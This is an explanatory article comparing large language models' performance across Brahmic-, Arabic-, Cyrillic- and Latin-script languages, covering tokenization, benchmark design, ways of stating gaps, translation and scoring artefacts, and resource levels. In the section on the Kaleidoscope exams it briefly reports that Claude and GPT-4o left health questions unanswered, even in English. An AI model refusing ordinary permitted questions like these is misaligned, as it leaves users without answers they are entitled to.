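# How well large language models work in Brahmic-, Arabic-, Cyrillic- and Latin-script languages

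## Four script groups, and what counts as a capability gap

Large language models work better in some languages than in others. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* documentation compares its models' scores in other languages with their English scores on Global-MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge that exists in 42 languages. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's four current models, reaches 96.6% of its English score in Hindi but 87.0% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and Benin. The gap is smaller for Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model, which reaches 99.4% in Hindi and 98.5% in Yoruba.

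If an unfamiliar script were the main obstacle, models would do better in Yoruba than in Hindi, because Yoruba uses the Latin letters of English with a few added marks, while Hindi uses Devanagari, which shares no letters with English. Even so, people often describe the gaps by writing system, with Latin-script languages on one side and Cyrillic, Arabic-script and Indian ones on the other. They also commonly describe them by resource level, the amount of usable training text available in a language, which researchers usually estimate from web crawls or Wikipedia. The two overlap enough to be easily confused, but a shortage of text and a badly handled script need different fixes. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on this question and concludes that gaps rarely arise because a language is inherently harder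 to model. It attributes them to developers' choices about how to split and encode text, how to sample training data, and how many dissimilar languages to fit into one model.

### How a model learns, and how researchers test it

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly after each prediction to make the right continuation more likely. These pieces, called tokens, are units from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of a word. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it. The number of tokens per word varies by language. *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025) reports an average of 1.32 in English and 2.80 in Hindi across five tokenizers.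 Later stages of training use sample answers and scored attempts to make the model an assistant that follows instructions.

A model uses the same parameters for every language, so what it learns from English text can improve its answers in Telugu. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. Without it, a model would be of little use in a language with few books and websites. Transfer is also why the amount of text in a language does not alone determine how well a model performs in it.

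Researchers measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the share of answers that are right. To compare languages, they use a parallel benchmark, which has the same questions in every language, usually translated from English. The capability gap is the difference between a model's score in one language and its score on the same task in English. This comparison assumes that the questions are the same, but a bad translation lowers the Telugu score even if the model's Telugu is perfect. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) raises this doubt about MGSM, a translated set of school mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, scored 1.2 points lower on MGSM in Telugu than in English, a gap small enough that it could come from the model or from the test.

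### Alphabets, abjads and Brahmic scripts

A script is a set of written signs. How those signs represent speech is a separate matter, and the linguist Comrie uses it in *Writing Systems* to classify the world's ways of writing.

An alphabet has letters for both consonants and vowels. English *rat* has three letters for three sounds, and so does Ukrainian кіт (*kit*, "cat"). Few alphabets strictly match one letter to one sound. Comrie cites English exceptions such as *rough* and *bough*, whereas Finnish spelling matches its sounds almost perfectly.

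An abjad mainly writes consonants. The Arabic word كتب has only the letters k, t and b, so readers use context to supply the vowels and tell whether it is *kataba* ("he wrote") or *kutub* ("books"). Arabic has marks for short vowels, but normal writing omits them, as the Unicode Consortium notes in its description of the script. Long vowels do have letters, such as the one for *ā* in كتاب (*kitāb*, "book"), so Arabic does not quite fit the definition in the Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms*, under which an abjad indicates only consonants.

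In Brahmic scripts, each consonant sign carries a built-in vowel, usually a short *a*, which added marks can change. In Hindi दिन (*din*, "day"), the letter द alone reads *da*, and the mark ि turns it into *di*. The last letter, न, is *na*, but Hindi speakers drop its vowel at the end of a word. Telugu works the same way with different shapes, so క is *ka* and కి is *ki*. Another sign, the virama, cancels the built-in vowel and lets neighbouring consonants fuse. The Hindi sign क्ष looks like one letter, but a computer stores it as three characters: *ka*, the virama and *ṣa*.

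An abjad leaves out information that the other scripts write down, but this need not make it the hardest for a language model. Pretraining in any language teaches a model to guess words from context, as human readers of Arabic do. Shani and colleagues point to a less obvious problem. Because the vowel marks are optional, the same word appears in more than one spelling, and what the model could learn about it is spread over the variants.

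### Labels of different kinds

The terms "Brahmic, abjad, Cyrillic and Latin" name three different kinds of thing. Brahmic is a family of scripts descended from the Brahmi writing of ancient India; the Unicode Consortium mentions a count of some 200 descendants. Abjad is a type of writing system. Cyrillic and Latin are single scripts of the same type, the alphabet.

The script groups also don't match linguists' types of writing system exactly. Linguists call the Brahmic type an abugida or alphasyllabary, but Bright (2000), in *A Matter of Typology*, also applies these terms to Ethiopian scripts, which are not Brahmic. Hebrew is written with an abjad but not in Arabic script. Comrie classes Uyghur, as written in northwestern China, and Arabic-script Kurdish as alphabetic even though they use Arabic letters, because they write all their vowels. A column for "abjads" in a table of test results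 usually covers Arabic, Persian, Urdu and perhaps Hebrew, so it is worth checking which languages are included.

The languages that matter most for the comparison sort as follows.

| Language | Script | Type | Language family |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | Alphabet | Indo-European (Germanic) |
| Czech | Latin | Alphabet | Indo-European (Slavic) |
| Yoruba | Latin | Alphabet | Niger-Congo |
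| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | Alphabet | Indo-European (Slavic) |
| Serbian | Cyrillic and Latin | Alphabet | Indo-European (Slavic) |
| Arabic | Arabic | Abjad | Afro-Asiatic (Semitic) |
| Persian | Arabic | Abjad | Indo-European (Iranian) |
| Hindi | Devanagari | Abugida (Brahmic) | Indo-European (Indo-Aryan) |
| Bengali | Bengali | Abugida (Brahmic) | Indo-European (Indo-Aryan) |
| Punjabi | Gurmukhi in India, Arabic in Pakistan | Abugida or abjad | Indo-European (Indo-Aryan) |
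| Telugu | Telugu | Abugida (Brahmic) | Dravidian |

A language's script does not reliably indicate its ancestry. Persian and Hindi are related, and both have the word *nām* for "name", but it is written نام in Persian and नाम in Hindi. Hindi and Telugu are unrelated, but both their scripts descend from Brahmi. Czech and Ukrainian are closely related, but Czech uses the Latin script and Ukrainian uses Cyrillic. Serbian and Punjabi are each written in two scripts in everyday use, which makes them unusually good for testing the effect of script while keeping the language the same.

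It can be hard to determine even which script a language uses. *GlotScript* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2023) compiles the scripts of more than 7,000 languages from several databases and reconciles conflicting entries. One database listed the Latin script for Persian, though Persian speakers seldom use that script outside text messages.

Languages within a script group also differ in resource level, and test scores reflect this. On Anthropic's figures for Claude Haiku 5.5, Latin-script languages range from 98.1% of the English score (Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese) down to 87.0% (Yoruba). The non-Latin-script languages on the list, including Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and Chinese, are all between 95.4% and 97.7%. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for twelve other models. Relative to English, all twelve lost more accuracy in Swahili (4.3 to 8.1 points),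 which uses Latin script, than in Arabic, Hindi or Russian. None lost more than 2.7 points in Malay, which also uses Latin script. Neither list is a random sample of languages, and Anthropic's includes no Cyrillic-script language, but script cannot explain differences this large between languages that share it.

### Right to left

Arabic, Persian and Urdu run from right to left, but this should not hinder a model on ordinary typed text, because direction affects only how the text is displayed. The Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm specification (Unicode Consortium, 2025) prescribes that computers store text in "logical order", which is in effect the order in which people read it. The word كتب is stored as k, then t, then b, and the display software puts the k at the right-hand edge. The tokenizer works on the stored sequence, so the model receives the first letter first, as in English.

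Hindi is written from left to right, but computers also store some of its characters in a different order from the one on the page. In दिन, the vowel mark appears to the left of its consonant, but the computer stores it after the consonant, in the order they are pronounced.

Display can go wrong when text directions mix, which happens constantly in Arabic because numbers and English words run from left to right within a right-to-left line. The Unicode bidirectional algorithm gives letters a strong direction and digits a weak one, while spaces and most punctuation are neutral and generally take their direction from the surrounding text. If a model ends an Arabic sentence with 10 − 4, the default rules keep the digits within each number in order, but the minus sign takes the Arabic text's direction and the screen shows 4 − 10. A pupil who reads this from left to right will get −6 instead of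 6, although the model wrote the sum correctly. The application should prevent this by isolating the formula from the surrounding text with invisible characters or, on a web page, the equivalent markup.

Test results agree with this account. Claude Haiku 5.5 has the same relative score in Arabic as in Hindi, 96.6%. Of the twelve models in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, six lost less in Arabic than in Hindi, five lost more and one lost the same. Arabic and Hindi differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't rule out a small effect of writing direction, but it does seem to rule out a large one. Direction can still matter outside typed text. A model that reads a photographed page has to handle it, and some software that extracts text from PDF files saves the letters from left to right as they appear on the page, which leaves Arabic words backwards.

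When a model does badly in Arabic or Persian, the right-to-left direction of the script is probably not the cause. It is a likely cause of garbled formulas, however, and switching to a different model will not fix those.

### Three ways to state a gap

Write *E* for a model's accuracy in English and *L* for its accuracy on the same questions in another language. There are three common ways to compare them:

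- the gap in points, *E* − *L*
- the relative score, *L* / *E*, as a percentage
- the error ratio, (100 − *L*) / (100 − *E*), with both accuracies in percent

If a model scores 95% in English and 90% in Telugu, it makes twice as many errors in Telugu (10 per 100 questions instead of 5). The difference looks smaller when expressed as a gap of 5 points or a relative score of 94.7%. For a teacher who has to catch the mistakes, the error ratio is the most relevant of the three measures.

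The measures can also rank cases differently. The first two rows below are invented; the third is a real result.

| English | Other language | Gap in points | Relative score | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5.0 | 94.7% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 55% | 5.0 | 91.7% | 1.1 |
| 62.2% | 66.9% (Hindi) | −4.7 | 107.6% | 0.9 |

The second row has the same gap in points as the first and a worse relative score, yet the second model's users meet hardly more errors in the other language than in English. The third row, from *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge across Indian languages, shows that a gap can be negative. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, did better in Hindi than in English. In the first version of that test, every model did better in English than in any Indian language. However, another language model graded the answers, and its grading may not have been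 equally strict in both languages.

Error ratios are unstable when scores are nearly perfect. A model that scores 99.9% in English and 99.5% in Telugu has an error ratio of 5, although the scores differ by only four questions in a thousand. Faulty translations also distort the ratio most when scores are this high. If a model scores 98% in English and bad translations spoil another 2% of the Telugu questions, its errors appear to double even though its Telugu is no worse than its English.

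Anthropic publishes each score only as a percentage of the model's English score, so readers can't work out the error rates. If Haiku 5.5 got 90% in English, its relative score of 87.0% for Yoruba would mean an accuracy of 78.3% and 2.2 times as many errors as in English. If it got 80%, its Yoruba accuracy would be 69.6%, with 1.5 times as many errors. Multiple-choice tests also overstate a model's ability in its weakest languages, because blind guessing among four options scores 25%.

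On any measure, a result depends on the model and the test as much as on the language. Eleven of the twelve models in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* lost between 2.9 and 5.2 points in Tamil, a relative of Telugu with its own Brahmic script. The twelfth lost 15.0, which looks like a fault in that model rather than an effect of Tamil. Small tests also add noise. If a model scores 95% in one language and 90% in another, with 100 questions in each and answers treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so the 5-point gap could easily be chance.

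Difficulty matters more than any of this. Jain and colleagues built puzzles that software can generate at any level of difficulty, so that a model's accuracy falls from nearly 100% on the easiest to nearly zero on the hardest. In one of them, the model gets a list of match results and has to rank all the players by strength, with the number of matches setting the difficulty. The researchers tried 20 levels of each puzzle, with 50 examples per level in each language, and fitted a smooth curve of accuracy against difficulty for every language. Their measure is the distance between the English curve and the other curve at the point where the two are furthest apart:

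gap = *f*(English, *c*\*) − *f*(language, *c*\*)

where *f* is accuracy on the fitted curve and *c*\* is the difficulty at which the two accuracies differ most.

On the ranking puzzle, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy in Telugu fell as much as 35 points below its accuracy in English, with a standard deviation of about 6. There was no gap on the easiest versions, where the model solved nearly everything in every language, or on the hardest, where it solved nearly nothing. The 35-point gap is a worst case by design and should not be compared directly with an average over a whole exam. The gap also varies by task. The same model showed no measurable Telugu gap on a puzzle that gives a starting room and a sequence of moves with uncertain outcomes, and asks for the eight rooms where the walk is most likely to end. Still, the ranking result affects how the 1.2-point gap on MGSM should be interpreted.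 MGSM is easy enough for current models that it leaves little room for a gap, so a school that used it to choose a Telugu tutor would learn almost nothing about how the model handles harder problems.

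## How large the gaps are on current models

The strongest models of late 2026 answer exam-style questions almost as well in Arabic, Hindi or Bengali as in English. Smaller models still fall behind. Anthropic gives relative scores on Global-MMLU for 15 languages, and six of them looked like this in November 2026:

| Language | Script | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
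| Spanish | Latin | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 99.6% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | Bengali | 99.2% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | Latin | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | Latin | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 87.0% |

Yoruba has the lowest score for every model and Swahili the second lowest, tied with Bengali for Fable 5.2. Yoruba and Swahili both use Latin script. Fable 5.2 does as well in Arabic as in French, and a tenth of a point better than in German or Italian. However, the list has few languages in non-Latin scripts. Arabic is the only one written in an abjad, and the only ones in Brahmic scripts are Hindi and Bengali, which are related. The list doesn't include Telugu or any language written in Cyrillic.

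The gap widens as models get smaller, but far faster in some languages than in others. Someone who picks the cheapest model therefore loses little performance in Spanish but a good deal in Yoruba.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gives an idea of the English scores behind these percentages. In its *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language*, the best models of early 2026 score 95% in English on an index that uses a shorter version of Global-MMLU. If Fable 5.2 also scores 95%, it makes about 50 errors per thousand questions in English, 56 in Hindi and 64 in Yoruba. Few users would notice the six extra errors per thousand in Hindi.

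The strong models' figures are less exact than they look because Anthropic leaves out questions that went unanswered or that its safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score. Fable 5.2's largest shortfall is smaller than that, so the omitted questions may have affected how its languages rank. Anthropic also ran every model at its maximum reasoning effort, so the gaps may be larger in a public service that lowers the effort to save time and money.

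### Earlier versions of the table

In October 2025, the best Yoruba score Anthropic reported was 78.9%, for Claude Opus 4, while Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 46.1%. By June 2026, the best reported score was 80.3%, and the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 had reached 52.7%. These scores rose to 98.5% and 87.0% in November, but the test also changed, so the increase does not reflect model progress alone.

The earlier pages used MMMLU, a version of the same English exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Global-MMLU combines translations by professionals, volunteers and Google Translate. Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MMLU-ProX* that it is hard to tell how much the translation quality varies between languages. No model appears in both the June and the November table, so the effect of the new test can't be separated from that of better models.

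Progress on the older test is easier to interpret, and it was uneven. Between Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, the relative score rose from 72.9% to 90.4% in Bengali, from 80.1% to 92.4% in Hindi and from 84.7% to 92.5% in Arabic, but by less than seven points in Yoruba. Part of the gain probably comes from extended thinking (reasoning at length before answering), which Anthropic used for Haiku 4.5 but not for Haiku 3.5. Extended thinking was also available in Yoruba, but it helped much less there.

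### Other developers, and the missing languages

Comparable figures for other companies' latest models are scarce. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, has results for coding, science, cybersecurity and computer use but no multilingual test. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported scores on human-translated MMLU questions in 13 languages. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that the reasoning version scored slightly higher than its predecessor, o3, in Hindi, Bengali and Yoruba and slightly lower in Arabic and Spanish.

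Google DeepMind reports only an average over the languages of MMMLU for Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The average is 88.4% for the largest model and 67.4% for the smallest. It doesn't show whether the small model performs about equally in every language or much better in Spanish than in Yoruba. Artificial Analysis gives separate scores for some languages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 95% in English and 94% in Hindi, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 95% and 92%. These scores don't cover Russian or Ukrainian either.

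The only results that compare all the script groups on the same questions are for models from 2025 and earlier. Xuan and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten answer options per question, to produce the same 11,829 questions in 29 languages. They gave each model five worked examples and had it reason before answering. The table shows the accuracy of two large Chinese open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters.

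| Language | Qwen3-235B (thinking) | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Czech | 80.5% | 76.8% | 77.5% | 63.2% |
| Serbian | 80.2% | 80.9% | 76.9% | 50.7% |
| Ukrainian | 78.8% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 61.3% |
| Russian | 77.0% | 76.4% | 71.2% | 65.2% |
| Arabic | 78.7% | 76.2% | 74.1% | 56.8% |
| Hindi | 78.7% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 47.8% |
| Bengali | 77.8% | 66.6% | 72.2% | 34.1% |
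| Telugu | 77.9% | 71.9% | 65.9% | 24.1% |
| Yoruba | 49.3% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 23.1% |

Results like those in the Phi-4 column show why people came to describe the gaps by script. Czech, Ukrainian and Russian score near the top, Arabic is in the middle, and Hindi, Bengali and Telugu are lower. Telugu is 47 points below English and barely ahead of Yoruba. In the Qwen3 column, the differences between scripts have almost disappeared. Telugu is only 2.8 points below English, closer than Russian, while Yoruba is still 31 points below. Anthropic's figures suggest that even the Yoruba gap has since shrunk a great deal in the best models, though they come from an easier test.

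Size alone narrows the gaps slowly. Xuan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, English accuracy rose from 59.2% to 71.8% and Hindi accuracy from 47.1% to about 62%, so the gap shrank from about 12 points to about 10. In Wolof, a language of Senegal, the smallest model got 5.6%, less than random guessing would give, and the largest got 26.1%.

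Reasoning made more difference, at least in Telugu. Thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's Telugu score from 51.0% to 70.3% and its English score only from 71.8% to 74.9%, so the gap fell from 20.8 points to 4.6. In Yoruba, the same mode lowered the score from 25.7% to 18.8%. The model may have understood Telugu, but not Yoruba, well enough to benefit from more reasoning. Because reasoning can affect languages so differently, the effort setting behind Anthropic's table also deserves attention.

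### Latin and Cyrillic since 2023

Earlier evidence suggested that models work less well in Cyrillic-script languages. *Polyglot or Not?* (Schott, Furman and Bhat, 2023) tested whether models could complete statements of fact in 20 languages, all in Latin or Cyrillic script. A model had to give the true ending of a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" a higher probability than the average for false endings, so guessing would score 50%. Meta's LLaMA-33B scored 89.4% in English and averaged 79.3% across the 20 languages. It did better in the Latin-script languages than in the Cyrillic-script ones (Bulgarian, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian), and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

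That test is weaker evidence than its tiny p-value suggests. With about 300,000 statements in the dataset, even a difference too small to matter in practice would be statistically significant. The test also can't isolate the effect of script, because the four Cyrillic languages also differ from the rest in how much of their text LLaMA was trained on. Schott and colleagues found that scores rose with the amount of relevant content in a language's Wikipedia. They also used Google Translate to translate the statements into every language but English.

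Czech and Ukrainian make a better comparison because they are closely related. In Xuan and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-R1 scores 76.8% in both. Ukrainian trails Czech by 0.2 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.1 for GPT-4.1 and 1.7 for Qwen3-235B with thinking, but leads by 0.7 for Qwen3-32B with thinking. The problem that held LLaMA back in Cyrillic, whatever it was, had mostly disappeared in these 2025 models, at least on multiple-choice questions.

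### Harder and different tasks

A small gap on exam questions does not guarantee a small gap elsewhere. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, described rooms from 100 simulated houses in words and asked about them in eight languages. The easiest questions ask where an object is. Harder ones ask what someone facing another way would see, or where everything ends up after several moves, and the last kind requires a structured map of the scene. Averaged over nine models and all levels, accuracy compared with English was:

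| Group | Languages | Gap from English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean scripts | Chinese, Japanese, Korean | −10.0 points |
| Latin | English, Spanish, German | −11.3 points |
| Thai | Thai | −20.0 points |
| Arabic | Arabic | −24.7 points |

These gaps are several times those on Global-MMLU, partly because the models are weaker. Five of the nine models have 10 billion parameters or fewer, and the others include GPT-4o, from 2024. Arabic is the only language representing the Arabic script, so we can't tell how much of that row's result is due to the language and how much to the use of an abjad. The test includes no Indian languages and no languages written in Cyrillic.

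Faulty translation could explain the gap, so Pan and colleagues had native speakers check every version and rewrite what sounded unnatural. At least three native speakers per language then attempted a sample of the questions. On questions about tracking changes in a room, they scored 42.3% in English and 37.6% in Arabic, while GPT-4o scored 52.4% and 29.8%. Three or so people per language is a small sample, but the Arabic speakers should have scored lower if the Arabic wording were badly flawed.

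DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash also scored exactly 29.8% in Arabic on this level, although the three models' scores differ in most other languages. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small Google model, scored 49.3%. Perhaps the three models with identical scores failed the same group of tasks outright, for instance because the scoring software did not accept the form of their Arabic answers. If so, part of the 24.7-point gap does not reflect spatial reasoning.

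A modest gap between languages in short documents can widen in long ones. Researchers at the University of Maryland, Microsoft and UMass Amherst built ONERULER, a test in 26 languages in which a model has to find a sentence containing a number inside a book-length text. *How Far Can AI Read?*, a summary by the United Nations University, reports that the accuracy gap between the five languages with the most Wikipedia articles and the five with the fewest was 11% at 8,000 tokens and 34% at 128,000. Hindi and Tamil were among the bottom six languages at the longer lengths.

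Neither script nor the amount of text in each language explains the rest of the ranking. Polish came first with 88%, English sixth with 83.9%, and Chinese fourth from the bottom with 62.1%. Many of the errors in Chinese came from models answering "none", which the instructions allowed, when the number was there. These errors come more from giving up too readily than from failing to read Chinese, and better instructions might fix them. The six models tested, which included Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini-high, are now old. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on a retrieval test with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens but gives no breakdown by language, so it is unclear whether Hindi has caught up.

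### Reading text from images

A model given a photograph of a worksheet or an official letter instead of typed text first has to recognise the characters. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on this in 158 scripts. It rendered sentences of real text as images in suitable fonts and counted a transcription as nearly perfect if at most 5% of its characters were wrong.

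The best model overall, Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, managed this for 95.3% of the Latin sentences. Its average was 82.7% over nine other widely used scripts, including Arabic, Cyrillic and Devanagari, and 7.7% over the remaining 148, where most models were below 2%. Devanagari and Thai are the only Brahmic scripts among the nine, and the rest, including Telugu, Tamil and Gujarati, are among the 148.

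The 7.7% figure for the last group is an average over 148 scripts, so it doesn't show how well a model reads Telugu. It gives equal weight to scripts that millions of people use and to ancient ones such as Linear B. A model that read eleven of the scripts perfectly and none of the others would have nearly the same average. Kargaran and colleagues write that the strongest models cope with up to about thirty scripts, and on average the models read Tamil better than Hebrew, even though Hebrew is in the middle group. An office that wants to process Telugu forms therefore has to test models on Telugu.

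Within the middle group, Cyrillic did comparatively well, with several models close to their Latin results. Arabic was the most uneven, with accuracy varying widely among the many languages that use the script. The models usually recognised the script but confused letters that look alike. In Devanagari, fused consonants caused many of the remaining errors. The design of a script therefore matters here, but so does the models' familiarity with it, because Kargaran and colleagues grouped the scripts by how common they are on the web.

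The models' errors can also be hard to notice. Averaged over all the scripts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote its answer in the wrong script 70.2% of the time and returned nothing only 0.5% of the time. A model given Gujarati may return fluent-looking Devanagari, and a clerk who can't read Gujarati would have no reason to suspect that it doesn't match the page. The main test also used clean images. All six models that Kargaran and colleagues retested did worse on versions made to look like old, worn documents.

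### From a lower score to a worse model

A model that scores lower in Yoruba than in English on the same test is not necessarily worse at Yoruba. Some tests have harder questions in one language than in another, some have scoring that works less well in one language, and some don't represent what people want from the model.

Start with translation. If a share *r* of the questions becomes unanswerable in translation, the model can only guess on those, and a gap appears even if it knows both languages equally well:

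apparent gap = *r* × (*E* − *g*)

where *E* is its accuracy in English and *g* its accuracy when it guesses, 25% with four options. Take Fable 5.2 and assume again that it gets 95% in English. Its Yoruba gap is then 1.4 points, and *r* need only be 2% to explain all of it. For the strongest models, in other words, a couple of bad translations per hundred questions could account for everything that is left.

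The same calculation leads to the opposite conclusion for small models. If Haiku 5.5 gets 90% in English, its gap on the same Yoruba questions is 11.7 points. Translation errors alone could produce that gap only if they made 18% of the questions unanswerable, and Fable 5.2 could hardly score 98.5% if that were true. Fable may answer some badly translated questions that Haiku can't, or its training data may have included the English originals, but most of Haiku's gap must come from the model itself rather than the translation.

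Checks of translation quality support the idea that translations are worst in the languages models handle worst. Xuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to translate MMLU-ProX, had other models look for mistakes, and asked two professional translators per language to rate a sample in 15 languages. On a five-point scale for accuracy, the Chinese translations scored 4.70, the Nepali 4.61 and the Yoruba 4.06. They had to retranslate only one subject, law in Yoruba. A language model is likely to translate worst into the languages that other models understand worst, so machine-translated tests tend to exaggerate the gaps between languages.

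Scoring can go wrong even when the translation is perfect. A program usually has to find the chosen option in the model's output, and an answer it can't find counts as an error. In the results of Xuan and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 59.9% in English and 70.1% in Czech, a difference that is unlikely to reflect its knowledge. InternLM3-8B, a small Chinese model, scores 28.9% in Serbian and 0.0% in Czech, which is worse than random guessing. Most likely the program did not recognise the format of the model's Czech answers.

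The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. With five worked examples instead of none, GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by 0.2 points in Hindi and by 21.2 points in Russian. The Russian change is larger than GPT-4.1's gap between English and any other language in the table above except Yoruba. A single low score in such a table, like GPT-4.1's in Russian, is therefore poor evidence about a language unless other models show the same dip.

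MMLU's questions come from English-language exams, and much of the law and history they cover is American. A correct answer in Yoruba to a question on American contract law shows that a model can use in Yoruba what it learned from English text. That is useful, but a pupil in Lagos needs Nigerian law, and models can score quite differently on questions about local facts. Global-MMLU marks which questions depend on a particular culture, so researchers can at least report those results separately.

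Like MGSM, Global-MMLU has become so easy for the best models that their scores can't differ much between languages. Some of the remaining errors probably come from faulty questions, which lower scores by the same amount in every language and so make the languages look more equal than they are.

A model can pass a multiple-choice test in Hindi without writing a sentence of Hindi. It has to understand the question, but it may reason in English and then answer with a letter. A relative score of 99.4% is therefore almost no evidence of whether its Hindi is grammatical, natural or at the right level for a ten-year-old. Scores on teaching tasks come closer to measuring this, and multiple-choice tests can't replace them.

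### Exams written in the language

*Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues, 2025) avoids bad translation by taking its 20,911 multiple-choice questions from real exams in 18 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Telugu, Arabic, Persian, Ukrainian, Russian and Serbian. The exams range from secondary-school papers to driving tests, and contributors who knew the languages gathered and checked the questions. About 55% of the questions depend on a picture, such as a diagram or a map.

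All the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better in Latin-script languages than in the others. The exams differ between languages in ways that would produce this gap by themselves, so the result doesn't show that script is the cause, even though the material is free of translation errors.

All 1,000 Telugu questions and all 126 Nepali ones depend on a picture, while for most of the other languages about half do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 73.5% of text questions right and 55.6% of those with pictures, so the pictures alone would put Telugu about 18 points behind a language tested only on text. Subject makes an even larger difference, with the best scores averaging 83.7% in the humanities and social sciences and 59.2% in science and mathematics. The Hindi questions cover twelve subjects, while the Serbian ones cover only one. Lithuanian had the highest score despite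 having far less text than English or Spanish, and Salazar and colleagues suggest that its exams suited the models because they were mostly in the humanities and social sciences.

Missing answers distort the comparison further. Pangea-7B, a small open model, gave no usable answer to 452 of the Telugu questions. Claude and GPT-4o left more questions unanswered in lower-resource languages with non-Latin scripts, but they also left many unanswered in English, where they declined to answer questions about health.

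Unlike translated tests, exams originally written in each language don't have the same questions in every language. They are good for comparing two models in Telugu, which is what a school needs to do when choosing a model for its Telugu pupils. But they are bad for comparing Telugu with English, which a ministry would need to do to find out whether those pupils get worse help than English-speaking ones.

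OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes a test that partly serves both. Each question was originally written in one of 12 languages or language varieties used in India, including Telugu, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The model answers in its own words, and a grader compares the answer with criteria that specialists wrote for that question. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages*, OpenAI built the test because existing multilingual tests had become too easy or relied too much on translation and multiple choice.

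Scores in Telugu and Punjabi are still not comparable with each other, because the questions differ. But OpenAI provides an English translation of every question so that others can check the material. Researchers could give the same model both versions, which would make a parallel test with English as the translated language. Any translation errors would then count against English, whereas they usually count against the other language.

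## Resource level: web text, Wikipedia and speakers

The usual explanation for low scores in languages like Yoruba and Telugu is that models had too little text to learn from. Outsiders can't directly measure how much usable text a language has (its resource level), because the companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data. The two most common public substitutes are Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly publishes copies of billions of web pages.

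*Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury et al., 2025) gives both figures for seven languages, along with the number of speakers, including second-language speakers. The table below keeps the paper's speaker numbers but uses Wikipedia counts from December 2026. It also has newer crawl shares for four languages, taken from Common Crawl's statistics by *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) and *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026).

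| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Wikipedia articles | Active Wikipedia editors | Speakers | Speakers per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40.58% (July 2026) | 7,274,000 | 252,465 | 1,500 million | 206 |
| Czech | 1.15% (March 2026) | 604,000 | 4,707 | 12 million | 20 |
| Persian | 0.70% (July 2026) | 1,121,000 | 8,429 | 127 million | 113 |
| Arabic | 0.65% (July 2026) | 1,342,000 | 5,443 | 411 million | 306 |
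| Ukrainian | 0.62% (March 2025) | 1,446,000 | 4,863 | 39 million | 27 |
| Hindi | 0.20% (March 2025) | 173,000 | 818 | 609 million | 3,530 |
| Telugu | 0.02% (March 2025) | 132,000 | 345 | 96 million | 727 |

The crawl shares come from three different months, but they change slowly. Between March 2025 and July 2026, Arabic's share fell from 0.68% to 0.65% and Persian's from 0.74% to 0.70%.

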